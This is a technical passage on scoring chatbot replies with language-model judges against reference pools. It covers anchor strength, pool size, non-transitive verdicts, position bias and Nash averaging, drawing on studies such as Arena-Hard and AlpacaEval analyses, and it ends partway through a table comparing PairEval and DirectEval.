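### Twenty-two models as anchors

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how the strength of an anchor model affects a ranking. They took the answers of 22 language models to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, 500 of them difficult questions on subjects such as software and mathematics and 250 of them creative writing requests. Five language models each compared every pair of answers to every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. From these, the researchers could work out the ranking each of the 22 models would have produced as the only anchor and check it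 against the ranking from all pairs.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the evaluator, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, whose ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the all-pairs ranking. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the top-ranked model, at 0.818. Of the 231 pairs formed by the 22 models, Gemma's ranking reversed 5 and o3's reversed 21. Anchors that ranked near the middle themselves did best, and those near the top and bottom did worst.

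The evidence against strong anchors is firmer than the evidence against weak ones. o3 was the worst anchor with all five evaluators, and its correlation fell as low as 0.662 with GPT-OSS 120B. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models according to DeepSeek-V3, was the second-worst anchor with that evaluator (0.827) but better than average with both GPT-OSS evaluators. When the researchers repeated the test with 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, the worst anchor was a weak model, Falcon 40B, which had a correlation of 0.600, compared with 0.964 for the two best anchors.

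The main reason is that lopsided contests don't separate the other models. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all 21 opponents. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if they get different verdicts against the anchor. The average share of informative prompts was highest with o3 Mini as the anchor, at 61%, and lowest with o3, at 45%. The share for o3 could exceed one third, even though o3 won every comparison on two thirds of the prompts, because the verdicts had five levels and a slight loss counted as different from a clear loss.

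If two samples each beat a reference with probability p and there are no draws, they get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is twice the Fisher information in one comparison and can't exceed 50%.

Informative prompts determine how large a benchmark has to be. The researchers calculated how many prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the better of two models, using a one-sided test at the 5% level:

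| Share of informative prompts won by the better model | Informative prompts needed | All prompts, with o3 Mini | All prompts, with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

The benchmark's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60% advantage with either anchor, but not a 55% advantage. With an anchor of average informativeness, detecting a 55% advantage takes 1,143 prompts, or 930 if the test also uses the size of each win.

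Wasted comparisons explain only part of the difference between anchors. The average anchor's agreement with people's votes on Chatbot Arena rose with the number of prompts, and at around 600 prompts it was nearly as high as the all-pairs ranking's. With o3 as the anchor, agreement was still far lower at 750 prompts, even though o3 then had about as many informative prompts as an average anchor has at 630. Across the 22 anchors, differences in informativeness accounted for 59% of the variation in agreement with the all-pairs ranking. Gemma, the best anchor, was only average in informativeness, at 58%.

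Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that choosing the anchor matters about as much as choosing the evaluator. The correlation with the human ranking differed by 0.181 to 0.305 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the evaluator, and by 0.181 between the best and worst evaluators when each used all pairs. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the anchor's importance, because there were 22 anchors but only five evaluators, and the best and worst of a larger set tend to lie further apart. Even so, using a default anchor can undo much of the benefit of choosing the evaluator carefully.

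The study ranks whole models, whereas a pool scores single samples. The information formula applies to each comparison in both cases, so the advice to avoid lopsided comparisons also holds for pools, but the study's correlations and percentages don't. A bad reference also does less harm than a bad anchor, because it spoils one comparison in 50 instead of all of them. If ten of the 50 references are useless, the standard error of the estimated quality rises by only 12%.

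"Mediocre" here means average among the samples under evaluation, so the right strength for a reference rises as the chatbot improves.

### Baselines in practice

The two best-known anchor benchmarks have changed their baselines as models improved. AlpacaEval first used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from 2022, and switched to a preview of GPT-4 Turbo in its second version. Arena-Hard started with a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and its second version uses o3 Mini for most prompts.

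The results with 22 anchors support Arena-Hard's newer choice, o3 Mini. With DeepSeek-V3 as the evaluator, it was the most informative anchor and had a correlation of 0.948 with the all-pairs ranking. AlpacaEval's newer choice, a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, looks worse. It had the second-lowest correlation, 0.782, in the test with 11 models.

An old baseline can still suit weaker models. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method tested on small language models. On Arena-Hard, one 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 50% to 54% after this training. GPT-4 is close to an ideal opponent for that model, but today's best models would probably beat GPT-4 almost every time.

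Earlier work suggested that strong references could be a problem. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used each of 18 models in turn as the reference and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. With most of the strong evaluators, agreement fell as the reference's Arena rating rose. The paper reports only the overall trend, which could hide lower agreement with the weakest references, so its finding is compatible with the upside-down U.

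Gao and colleagues also found that a single reference can be enough if the evaluator is good. With GPT-4o judging answers to Arena-Hard's prompts, the Spearman correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.953 when GPT-4 was the only reference and 0.944 when all pairs were compared. With weaker evaluators, the correlation was lower with one reference than with all pairs, falling from 0.841 to 0.721 for Qwen2.5 72B and from 0.810 to 0.715 for GPT-4o mini. Additional references may help weaker evaluators more because these evaluators make more mistakes that can be averaged out.

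Using several anchors avoids having to guess how strong a single anchor should be. WildBench uses three baselines, and *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* uses three anchors, so answers of very different quality can each be compared with at least one reference of fairly similar quality. The latter paper uses these comparisons to supplement a small set of answers that people or answer keys have marked right or wrong. At each level of difficulty, its method uses only differences from the average comparison result, so an anchor that is too strong doesn't bias the estimated accuracy, though it may make the comparisons less useful.

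The references should also match the samples in length. Language models tend to score longer answers higher, so a very short reference may lose because of its length rather than its quality. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used the reply of median length as an anchor to find the best and worst of up to 32 replies to the same question. The evaluator scored each reply together with the anchor from 0 to 10, in both orders, and the replies were ranked by the difference in scores. With a pool of 50, the developer can instead give the references the same mix of lengths as the samples.

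### One level of quality or several?

Suppose the developer expects the average reply to have latent quality 0. All 50 references could have quality 0 too, or there could be ten at each of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard error of a reply's estimated quality would be:

| Quality of the reply | All references at 0 | Spread from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
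| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.75 |

The errors are the same for negative qualities. The concentrated pool is more precise for replies within about 1.6 units of the average, which is 89% of them if their qualities follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. But its advantage there is small, and the spread pool is much better for unusually good or bad replies, so the spread pool is safer for a developer who isn't sure how good the replies will be.

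The best pool also depends on what the scores are for. A developer who wants to discard the worst 200 of 2,000 replies needs precise scores near the cut-off, which is 1.28 standard deviations below the average. If the standard deviation is 1, references at the cut-off give 47% more information about borderline replies than references at the average. If the standard deviation is 2, they give nearly four times as much.

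Using references of varied quality becomes more important as the evaluator becomes more accurate. If an evaluator never makes a mistake, a pool of 50 equally good references can only show whether a reply is better than them, worse or equally good. With 50 references of different quality, the same evaluator could sort replies into 51 groups, even without declaring draws. A pool that worked well with an error-prone evaluator may therefore have too narrow a range of quality for a more accurate one.

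*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that removing the strongest references from a pool increased prediction error much more than removing the weakest ones. The study estimated how well new language models would do on hard tasks, using only their correct answers to easier ones. An evaluator saw two correct answers and guessed which came from the more capable model. The references were seven or eight models from the previous six months whose abilities were already known. The result fits the information formula, because many of the new models were better than most of the references.

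However, the errors didn't grow as the new models moved further beyond the strongest reference, possibly because the evaluator's guesses were so uncertain that even a large gap in ability didn't make the results certain. The acceptable distance between references and samples therefore depends on the evaluator, and the developer should measure it.

The developer can do that with a small pilot, comparing 40 replies with a larger set of candidate references and dropping the candidates that almost always win or almost always lose. In the study with 22 anchors, estimates of each anchor's informativeness from ten prompts and at least eight models had a correlation above 0.91 with the full results, and they consistently identified the worst anchors.

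### How many references?

If a sample wins a comparison with probability p, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). The variance of the average of K independent results is p(1 − p)/K, so the standard error of the pool score is

√(p(1 − p)/K).

If a sample is equally likely to win or lose each comparison, the standard error of its score is 0.07 with 50 references and 0.29 with three. With three references, such a sample gets a score of 0 or 1 a quarter of the time.

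The expression p(1 − p), which measured information earlier, also measures the noise in a comparison. A lopsided comparison adds little noise to the score, but its result also changes little when the sample's quality changes, and this second effect is stronger. With 50 references and a 95% chance of winning each comparison, the standard error is only 0.03 for the score but 0.65 for latent quality, which is more than twice the latent-quality error at even odds.

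Draws also reduce the noise. The reply about the running club had 27 draws and a half-point score of 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.05, so it may be no better than the pool.

The number of references that a developer needs depends on how much the samples differ. Suppose their qualities follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, all the references are average, and there are no draws. The table shows how closely the scores would correlate with the expected scores, which contain no noise:

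| References | Standard error at even odds | Correlation with expected scores | Comparisons for 2,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 100,000 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 400,000 |

Increasing the pool from three references to 50 makes a large difference, with little further gain by 200. If the table roughly describes Zhou and Xu's experiment, even an unlimited number of references would have raised the correlation between their scores and human ratings of stories only from 0.389 to about 0.41. Most of the disagreement must have come from other sources, such as the classifier's errors and the human ratings.

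Telling two similar replies apart takes more references. If one reply wins 50% of its comparisons and another wins 60%, a pool of 50 ranks them correctly about 84% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 130 references.

All these figures assume that the evaluator's mistakes are independent. If it dislikes a reply's informal tone, it may mark the reply down against every reference, and a larger pool won't correct that. Suppose that, for replies of the same quality, any two results of the same reply have a correlation of 0.1. Fifty comparisons are then worth only

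50/(1 + 49 × 0.1) = 8.5

independent ones, and no number of references can be worth more than ten. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* found something similar when it varied the number of test questions. In one set of mathematics comparisons, adding questions made the predictions worse, probably because the evaluator kept repeating the same kind of mistake.

Adding anchors also had limited benefits in the study with 22 models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with one random anchor and added others one at a time, averaging the results over 40 random orders. Rankings based on a single anchor had a mean correlation of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking. Using all 22 anchors must give a correlation of 1, because the method then compares all pairs. The other 21 anchors could therefore add only 0.08, while replacing the strongest anchor with a random one added 0.10.

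When ranking models, a developer can also add prompts. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of comparisons, using more prompts gave better rankings than comparing more models on each prompt. A developer scoring a single reply can't do this, because the reply answers only one prompt.

### Evaluator noise and the luck of the pool

Two kinds of chance affect a pool score. The evaluator could have given different verdicts on the same pairs, and the developer could have picked different references. The formula p(1 − p)/K covers both if the references are a random selection from a large collection and p is the sample's average chance of beating one of them. The variance then splits into two parts:

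p(1 − p)/K = (average of pₖ(1 − pₖ))/K + (variance of pₖ)/K,

where pₖ is the chance of beating reference k. The first part on the right is evaluator noise and the second is the luck of the pool. If the references' qualities have standard deviation 1, the 0.25 for an average sample splits into 0.207 and 0.043. In a pool of 50, evaluator noise then has a standard deviation of 0.064 and luck one of 0.029.

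Luck matters less than these numbers suggest, because it shifts all the samples' scores together. For two replies with qualities 0 and 1, luck typically shifts each score by about 0.03 but shifts the gap between the scores by only 0.007. Evaluator noise is separate for each reply, so it doesn't cancel, and it shifts the gap by about 0.09.

A developer who only wants to rank the replies can therefore mostly ignore luck in which references were chosen. Luck matters more for claims about the whole batch, but calibration largely removes its effect, because the developer then knows how strong the chosen references are.

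Repeating the comparisons with the same references reduces only the evaluator noise, and only if the verdicts can change. Many developers set the evaluator, a language model, to always choose its most probable output, so repeating a comparison normally gives the same verdict. They need new references to reduce the noise.

### Where should the references come from?

If all 2,000 replies answer the same complaint, the chatbot itself is a convenient source of references. Fifty of its other replies to that complaint will usually have suitable lengths, and their average quality will be close to that of the replies being evaluated.

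If the reference replies answer 2,000 different complaints, an evaluator that sees the complaint behind the new reply will usually reject a reference written for a different complaint. The result is then nearly certain, so we learn little from it about the new reply.

Separate references for each complaint avoid this problem, but five per complaint would require 10,000 additional replies. Some pools will also happen to be stronger than others, and this difference no longer cancels when comparing replies to different complaints. If the references' qualities again have standard deviation 1, pools of five add an error of about 0.13 to the difference between the scores of two average replies. The developer can reduce this error by having the same five models write references for every complaint, so that no complaint gets an unusually strong or weak set of writers.

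Whether a person or a machine wrote the references matters mainly because it affects how strong they are. Zhou and Xu trained their classifier on labels that always ranked human text above machine text, so human references would probably have beaten nearly all their samples. In OpenAI's GDPval, by contrast, the human professionals were useful opponents for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which beat them only about half the time, but they are less informative for newer models that rarely lose. If the references are human, the evaluator may also recognise machine writing and judge by that, which would make many of the verdicts identical.

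References can also become outdated when new models produce a different kind of output. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, pools from late 2024 worked badly for the first *reasoning models*, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. For five of these models, the estimates of mathematical ability were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Hiding the reasoning from the evaluator roughly halved the squared error but left it far higher than for other models. The evaluators dated from the same period as the references, so either could have caused the errors.

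Language models can favour their own writing, so it may matter whether the references come from the evaluator's own model family. If the evaluator overrates texts from its family by a fixed amount, references from that family are harder for other samples to beat, but the order of those samples stays the same. Samples from the evaluator's family keep their unfair advantage whatever the references are, because the evaluator overrates the samples themselves. To remove that advantage, the developer needs a different evaluator.

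Two sets of results suggest that references from the evaluator's own model family do little harm. In the study with known reference models, the evaluator was itself one of the references, and leaving out the comparisons in which it judged its own answers didn't affect the results. The study with 22 anchors included five Qwen anchors and two Qwen evaluators. On average, the rankings from the Qwen anchors correlated better with the human ranking than those from all anchors, by about 0.03 for both the Qwen evaluators and the other three.

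## When does changing the pool change the order of the samples?

If every comparison depends on a single measure of quality, changing the pool changes the scores but not the expected order of the samples. The order of two samples can depend on the pool only if one does better against some references and the other does better against the rest.

Suppose an evaluator compares two replies, A and B, with each of two references. Reference X is rather cold, so the evaluator judges by tone. A is friendlier than X, and B is colder. Reference Y gives a wrong date, so the evaluator judges by accuracy. B has its dates right, and A has two wrong.

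| | Against X | Against Y | Score with X and Y | Score with X, X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | wins | loses | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Reply B | loses | wins | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The second copy of X adds no information about either reply, but it puts A ahead, just as a second copy of Y would put B ahead.

The verdicts form a loop, since A beats X, X beats B, B beats Y and Y beats A. No ranking fits them, so these preferences are non-transitive. If the evaluator compared A with B directly, either verdict would complete a cycle of three: A over B, B over Y and Y over A, or B over A, A over X and X over B. But scoring against a pool never compares A with B, so the developer wouldn't see the cycle of three.

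The order can also change without any cycle. Suppose reply A beats reference X 90% of the time and reference Y 55% of the time, while reply B beats each of them 70% of the time. Both replies usually beat both references, so the ranking is consistent. With one copy of each reference in the pool, A has the higher average win rate, 0.725 to 0.70. Adding a second copy of Y lowers A's average to 0.67 and leaves B's at 0.70, which puts B ahead.

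### Non-transitive verdicts on AlpacaEval

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for both kinds of inconsistency in judgments of 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each judged every pair of answers twice in each order. For each evaluator, the researchers averaged the four probabilities that a given answer was better, and treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a draw.

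They then took three models at a time and counted the prompts on which the three results didn't fit a ranking. This count includes cycles and patterns with draws, such as A beating B, B beating C, and A only drawing with C. The last two columns show the count without the draw band, when almost all the remaining cases are real cycles.

| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no draws | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no draws |
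|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 21.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| One ahead of two similar ones | 6.0% | 22.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| One behind two similar ones | 4.0% | 22.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| All similar | 8.5% | 20.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

Real cycles were therefore rare with both evaluators. With GPT-4-Turbo, they were most common among models of similar quality, where a small error can reverse a verdict.

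To measure softer deviations, Xu and colleagues used the fact that leads add up in the Bradley-Terry model. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A should lead C by 2 and win 88% of the time. They predicted each pair's win rate from the other two pairs and measured how far the prediction was from the actual rate. The average deviation was about twice as large for GPT-3.5-Turbo as for GPT-4-Turbo.

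When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts, they found no cycles between models, but the win rates were still not fully consistent. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers were level with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. With consistent preferences, GPT-4-Turbo's answers would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but they won 72% of the time.

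Such deviations made the ranking depend on the baseline. The researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in every ranking. On average, 61% of the models kept their rank from one ranking to another.

These two figures somewhat overstate the problem. A single swap changes the rank of two models, and some swaps must be due to chance, because the standard error of a win rate over 805 prompts can be up to 1.8 percentage points. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that the order of newer models depended on the anchor, but in that case wasted, lopsided comparisons explained much of the difference.

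### The part played by position bias

Most of the non-transitive results came from prompts where the evaluator's preference changed with the order of the answers. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the three similar models, its preferences for all three pairs were the same in both orders on 217 prompts. Only one of those prompts gave a non-transitive result, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause and that the evaluator's criteria can also be inconsistent, but in this group of models the second cause explains only one non-transitive result.

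GPT-3.5-Turbo had a much stronger position bias, which affected at least one pair on more than 96% of the prompts. With a bias this strong, averaging the two orders often gives a value near 0.5. This explains why so many of its results were non-transitive when values near 0.5 counted as draws, and why so few were when those values didn't count as draws.

Judging each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive results by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random. With a random order and a single judgement per pair, the models' overall results included a cycle in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

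When asked to reason before answering, GPT-4-Turbo kept the same preferences in both orders on more prompts (301 instead of 217), but the number of non-transitive prompts rose from 68 to 153. Reasoning may make each judgement more confident, so that two opposite judgements cancel to almost exactly 0.5 and count as a draw. Giving the evaluator a checklist without asking for reasoning lowered the number of non-transitive prompts only slightly, to 64.

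### Newer evaluators

An evaluator that chose winners by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in 25% of all triples. Several studies from 2026 found far fewer. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four evaluators, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compare summaries of 200 news articles by four models. They tested two prompt layouts, with the article before or after the summaries. Among triples in which all three verdicts stayed the same when the two summaries were swapped, at most 1.7% were cycles for any combination of evaluator and layout, and four of the eight combinations had none.

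But only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples passed that filter. In the rest, at least one verdict changed with the order, so the low cycle rate applies only to triples whose verdicts all stayed the same.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small evaluators, including GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 reading texts and 200 student essays. It treated verdicts that changed with the order of the two texts as draws, and found no pure cycles. In between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples, however, A drew with B and B drew with C, but A and C didn't draw. This needn't be a contradiction. If each of three essays is slightly better than the next, an evaluator may be unable to separate neighbours but still detect the difference between the first and the third.

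These patterns also did little damage to the rankings. On the reading texts, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, and 27% of its triples were non-transitive. Its ranking still had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the human ranking, about the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which gave the same verdict in both orders for 78% of pairs. Most of the inconsistency was on pairs of similar quality, and an error on such a pair can only swap close neighbours in the ranking. Consistency on pairs far apart in quality predicted the accuracy of the ranking much better.

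Cycles seem to be more common in some tasks than in others. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

A low cycle rate doesn't prove that verdicts follow one line, as the example with 90%, 55% and 70% shows. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested directly whether they do. If verdicts follow one line, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. Seven open-weight models compared every pair of items within four sets of 50: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

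These items are quite unlike replies to a complaint, and a test with many repeated comparisons can detect departures too small to matter. Chawla and colleagues still offer a useful explanation. They suggest that a model's verdicts mix several orderings, each internally consistent, and such a mixture often predicted new comparisons better than a single ordering did.

Changing the pool can reverse the order of two replies when the evaluator uses a mixture of criteria. Suppose an evaluator judges by accuracy half the time and by tone the other half. One reply has quality 0 on accuracy and 4 on tone, another has 1.5 on both, and each reference is equally good on both. The second reply scores higher than the first against references at 0 but lower against references at 2. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of two chatbots with differently spread replies.

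Asking about accuracy and tone separately should therefore help. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that judging each criterion separately reduced non-transitivity but didn't remove it, because verdicts on a single criterion can be inconsistent too.

### Comparing everything with everything

Xu and colleagues propose replacing the fixed baseline with a tournament in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. They compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. "Length-controlled" figures include a correction for the evaluator's preference for long answers:

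| | Spearman, one baseline | Spearman, all pairs | Kendall, one baseline | Kendall, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled | 0.950 | 0.964 | 0.821 | 0.863 |
| Uncorrected | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.632 | 0.684 |

The 20 models form 190 pairs, and the rise in the length-controlled Kendall correlation means that the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13. This is a small gain for about ten times as many comparisons, and correcting for length helped far more. Some of the drop may come from just having more data.

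The order in a full tournament also depends on the opponents. When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry order is the same as the order by total wins. Each model's result is then its pool score against all the other competitors, and entering several copies of one competitor can change the order. The advantage of a full tournament is that nobody has to choose a baseline, and no single model has much influence.

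The researchers also designed a tournament with fewer pairings, called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM. Models join one at a time. Each new model is first paired with a random opponent, which gives a rough estimate of its strength, and then repeatedly with the opponent closest to its current estimate. The number of opponents it is paired with grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so 20 models need 65 pairings instead of 190. SWIM's rankings agreed with the human ranking almost as well as those from the full tournament.

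For 2,000 replies, SWIM would take about 20,000 comparisons, a fifth of what a pool of 50 requires. But each pairing of models covered 805 prompts, while a single reply gets only one verdict per opponent. Even with 11 perfectly matched opponents, the standard error of a reply's estimated latent quality would be at least 0.60, about twice the error with 50 well-matched references.

Both tournaments also lack the main convenience of a pool, because each new reply would have to enter the tournament and could change the positions of all the earlier ones. In SWIM, different replies are compared with different opponents, so the developer can't compare their raw points.

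### Duplicate references

Near-copies are common in a pool, though exact copies are easy to avoid. If the 50 references come from one chatbot, 20 of them may be almost the same polite apology. A reply that does well against that apology then gets credit for it 20 times.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, studied this problem in tournaments between game-playing programs. In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three have the same average score. Adding a copy of C gives B another near-certain win and A another near-certain loss. If each program's average includes a draw against itself, the scores become 0.38 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.50 for C, although no program's ability has changed.

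A rating method is *clone-invariant* if adding a copy of a competitor leaves all the existing ratings unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. Pool scores and Elo ratings are not clone-invariant.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging*, which keeps ratings the same when a copy of a competitor is added. The method is based on a game in which two players each choose a mix of competitors. If both choose a mix that no other mix beats on average, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing their choice alone. If there are several such mixes, the method uses the most even one. It then rates each competitor by its average result against that mix, measured in log-odds, which correspond to leads in latent quality. In the example, A, B and C each get a weight of 1/3. When the copy of C is added, A and B keep their 1/3 while C and its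 copy get 1/6 each, so all the competitors remain level.

The method has a serious drawback in an ordinary pool. If the verdicts fit a single ranking, all the weight goes to the strongest reference, because no mix can beat it. A pool of 50 references then works like a pool containing only the strongest one, which most samples lose to. The weights can also change abruptly. In another of the paper's examples, a tiny change in the results moves the weights of three competitors from ½, 0 and ½ to 1, 0 and 0.

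Nash averaging also tends to produce ties at the top. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players of 54 Atari games, the human player tied with the best programs. They acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to want a different mix.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended clone invariance to games with more than two players, such as two language models and a player who chooses the task. Its method finds a joint plan of play that makes each player lose as much as possible by leaving it, then rates each option by what a player would gain or lose by switching to it. Solving a series of linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem, gives the ratings.

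GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, and each was especially good at a different task. The tie may describe the four models fairly, but ties are little help to a developer who has to choose exactly 200 replies to discard.

In a two-player zero-sum game, deviation ratings equal Nash averages up to a constant, so they offer no advantage over Nash averages for a plain pool. The developer would do better to read the references and keep only one from each group of near-copies.

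### Does averaging solve the problem?

Averaging over many prompts can hide cycles that are common on single prompts. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four evaluators compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles for coherence. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but 33% to 50% of the articles had at least one, and on the worst article 30% of the triples were cycles. Gupta and Kumar also ranked the summarising systems in the order that contradicted the fewest verdicts. Compared with ranking by win rate, this agreed better with human judgement for one evaluator, worse for another and equally well for two. The cycles therefore hardly mattered for ranking whole systems, though they mattered a great deal for choosing the best summary of the worst article.

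A single reply's pool score averages the evaluator's verdicts over the references. Odd verdicts partly cancel if they differ from one reference to the next, but not if the evaluator gives the same odd verdict for many references.

Suppose half of all possible references are like X and half are like Y. A random pool of 50 will rarely contain exactly 25 of each, and the gap between A and B will typically be about 0.14 in either direction. On a single line, random variation in the pool shifted the gap between two replies by only 0.007. Increasing the pool to 200 references reduces the typical gap between A and B to 0.07.

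But if 60% of possible references are like X, a larger pool only makes it more certain that A wins, by 0.6 to 0.4. That order is right for this mix of references but would be wrong if 60% were like Y. The developer has to decide which mix represents the competition that matters, because more comparisons can't determine that.

### Checks on a pool

The developer can test a pool by splitting it into two halves of 25, scoring all 2,000 replies against each half and correlating the two sets of scores. This needs no new comparisons because the verdicts already exist. Even if all the verdicts depend on a single scale of quality, chance keeps the correlation below 1. It would be about 0.84 if the replies' qualities follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, all the references are of average quality and there are no draws.

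A random split mainly measures the effect of chance, because both halves contain roughly the same mix of references. Also splitting the references by kind, such as short and long or from two different models, shows whether the mix matters. The halves should have similar average strength and spread, and near-copies should stay in the same half. If random halves correlate at 0.84 but short and long references only at 0.6, the order of the replies depends on how many of each kind the pool contains. If one half held references like X and the other held references like Y, A would come first in one list and B in the other.

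An evaluator can produce the same cycle every time, so repeating the whole evaluation is not a substitute for checking for cycles. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three language models decide which of two people should get housing help or emergency care first. The Llama model produced the fewest cycles, but the Qwen model gave the most repeatable rankings.

They recommend checking for cycles with a formula by the statisticians Kendall and Smith. In every triple without a cycle, exactly one member beats the other two. If reference i beats wᵢ of the others, it is that member in wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2 triples. With n references and no draws, the number of cycles is therefore

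n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

A pool of 50 has 19,600 triples. At most 5,200 of them can be cycles, and about 4,900 would be if coin tosses decided the comparisons. A developer who has already run the 1,225 comparisons among the references for calibration can count the cycles immediately.

A single reference can also cause problems. When Chawla and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 14B which of two cities had more people, 13.8% of the triples that included Denver broke the single-line rule, compared with 5.7% of all triples. The model's answers seemed to mix one ordering that put Denver 41st of the 50 cities with others that put it third.

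To find such a reference, the developer can correlate each reference's verdicts on the 2,000 replies with the replies' scores against the other 49. Under the same assumptions as before, a normal reference has a correlation of about 0.4, so a correlation near 0 or below stands out. A reference that almost always wins or loses will also have a low correlation, because its verdicts hardly vary, so the developer should check win rates first.

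The developer should then read the odd reference and remove it if it is garbled or answers a different complaint. But if it is the only reference that gets the law right, its results may differ from the rest because comparisons with the other 49 favor samples with a better tone. In that case, removing it would make the pool more consistent but worse.

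## Is it better than asking for a rating directly?

Comparing a sample with a pool of 50 takes at least 50 times as many judgements as rating it once, and each comparison includes two replies instead of one. Pool scoring therefore has to be much more accurate than a direct rating to justify the extra work.

### How many comparisons is a rating worth?

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that people's comparisons gave more accurate estimates than their ratings when the comparisons' own noise was low enough. In its experiments on a variety of tasks, ratings often contained much more noise per judgement than comparisons. Ratings could never do worse if people compared two items by first rating each one, because the two ratings would show which item won and also carry more information. A mark out of 100 can take about 100 values, while a comparison without draws has only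 two outcomes. But the paper points out that people don't compare items this way.

If all the errors are random, the break-even point is easy to calculate. A rating whose error has standard deviation s, in units of latent quality, has Fisher information 1/s². An even comparison has 0.25, so one rating is worth

4/s²

even comparisons. That is four comparisons if s is 1, and one if s is 2. To match a pool of 50 well-chosen references, a single rating would need an error of only 0.28 units.

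Biases don't average out. A comparison largely cancels an evaluator's overall severity, but not a preference for long replies. Finding out whether comparing or rating makes such biases worse requires experiments in which the same evaluator does both.

### PairEval and DirectEval

*PairEval* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) scored each chatbot reply by comparing it with three human-written replies from other conversations, chosen at random from the DailyDialog collection. It used the same three for all six test sets. The evaluator received each reply together with its own conversation, so it could judge how well each one fitted its context. *PairEval* presented every pair in both orders and averaged the six probabilities that the chatbot's reply was better.

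The evaluator was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Park and colleagues trained it further on pairs of replies, one real and one unsuitable. The unsuitable reply was either a random line from another conversation or one that people had written to sound relevant without fitting. They also trained a version called DirectEval, which used the same model and examples, to predict whether a single reply was good, and used its probability of "Yes" as a rating.

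The table gives the correlations with human ratings. Pearson's coefficient depends on the spacing of the scores, Spearman's only on their order.

| Test set | Pearson, DirectEval | Pearson, PairEval | Spearman, DirectEval | Spearman, PairEval |
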